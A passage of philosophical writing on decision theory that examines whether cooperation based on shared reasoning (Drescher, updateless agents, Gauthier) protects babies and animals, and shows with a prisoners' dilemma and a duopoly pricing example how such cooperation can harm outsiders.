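A more serious objection is that the argument protects only people whose treatment of the agent depends on the same reasoning as her treatment of them. Babies can't reason as Fiona does, but Drescher's indirect version may still cover them, because Fiona was once a baby and the adults who cared for her may have reasoned as she does. It doesn't cover dogs, because no dog's choice depends on her decision function and she was never a dog that someone who reasons like her could have helped. An updateless agent might answer that she could have been a dog and should choose her policy as if she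 didn't know whether she was one. But it is unclear what it means to say she could have been a dog, or how much weight a selfish agent should give that possibility. Gauthier accepted a similar limit and left animals outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

Shared reasoning can also hurt outsiders. The original prisoners are suspects, and if both are guilty, their cooperation helps them escape punishment. Similarly, Roemer's fishers could be two companies selling the same product, at a price of $120 minus $1 for every unit they produce together. Ordinary competition gives a price of $40, and Kantian reasoning raises it to $60, at the customers' expense. If Fiona ran one of the companies and a copy of her ran the other, she would charge $60 too, unless she cared about the customers.
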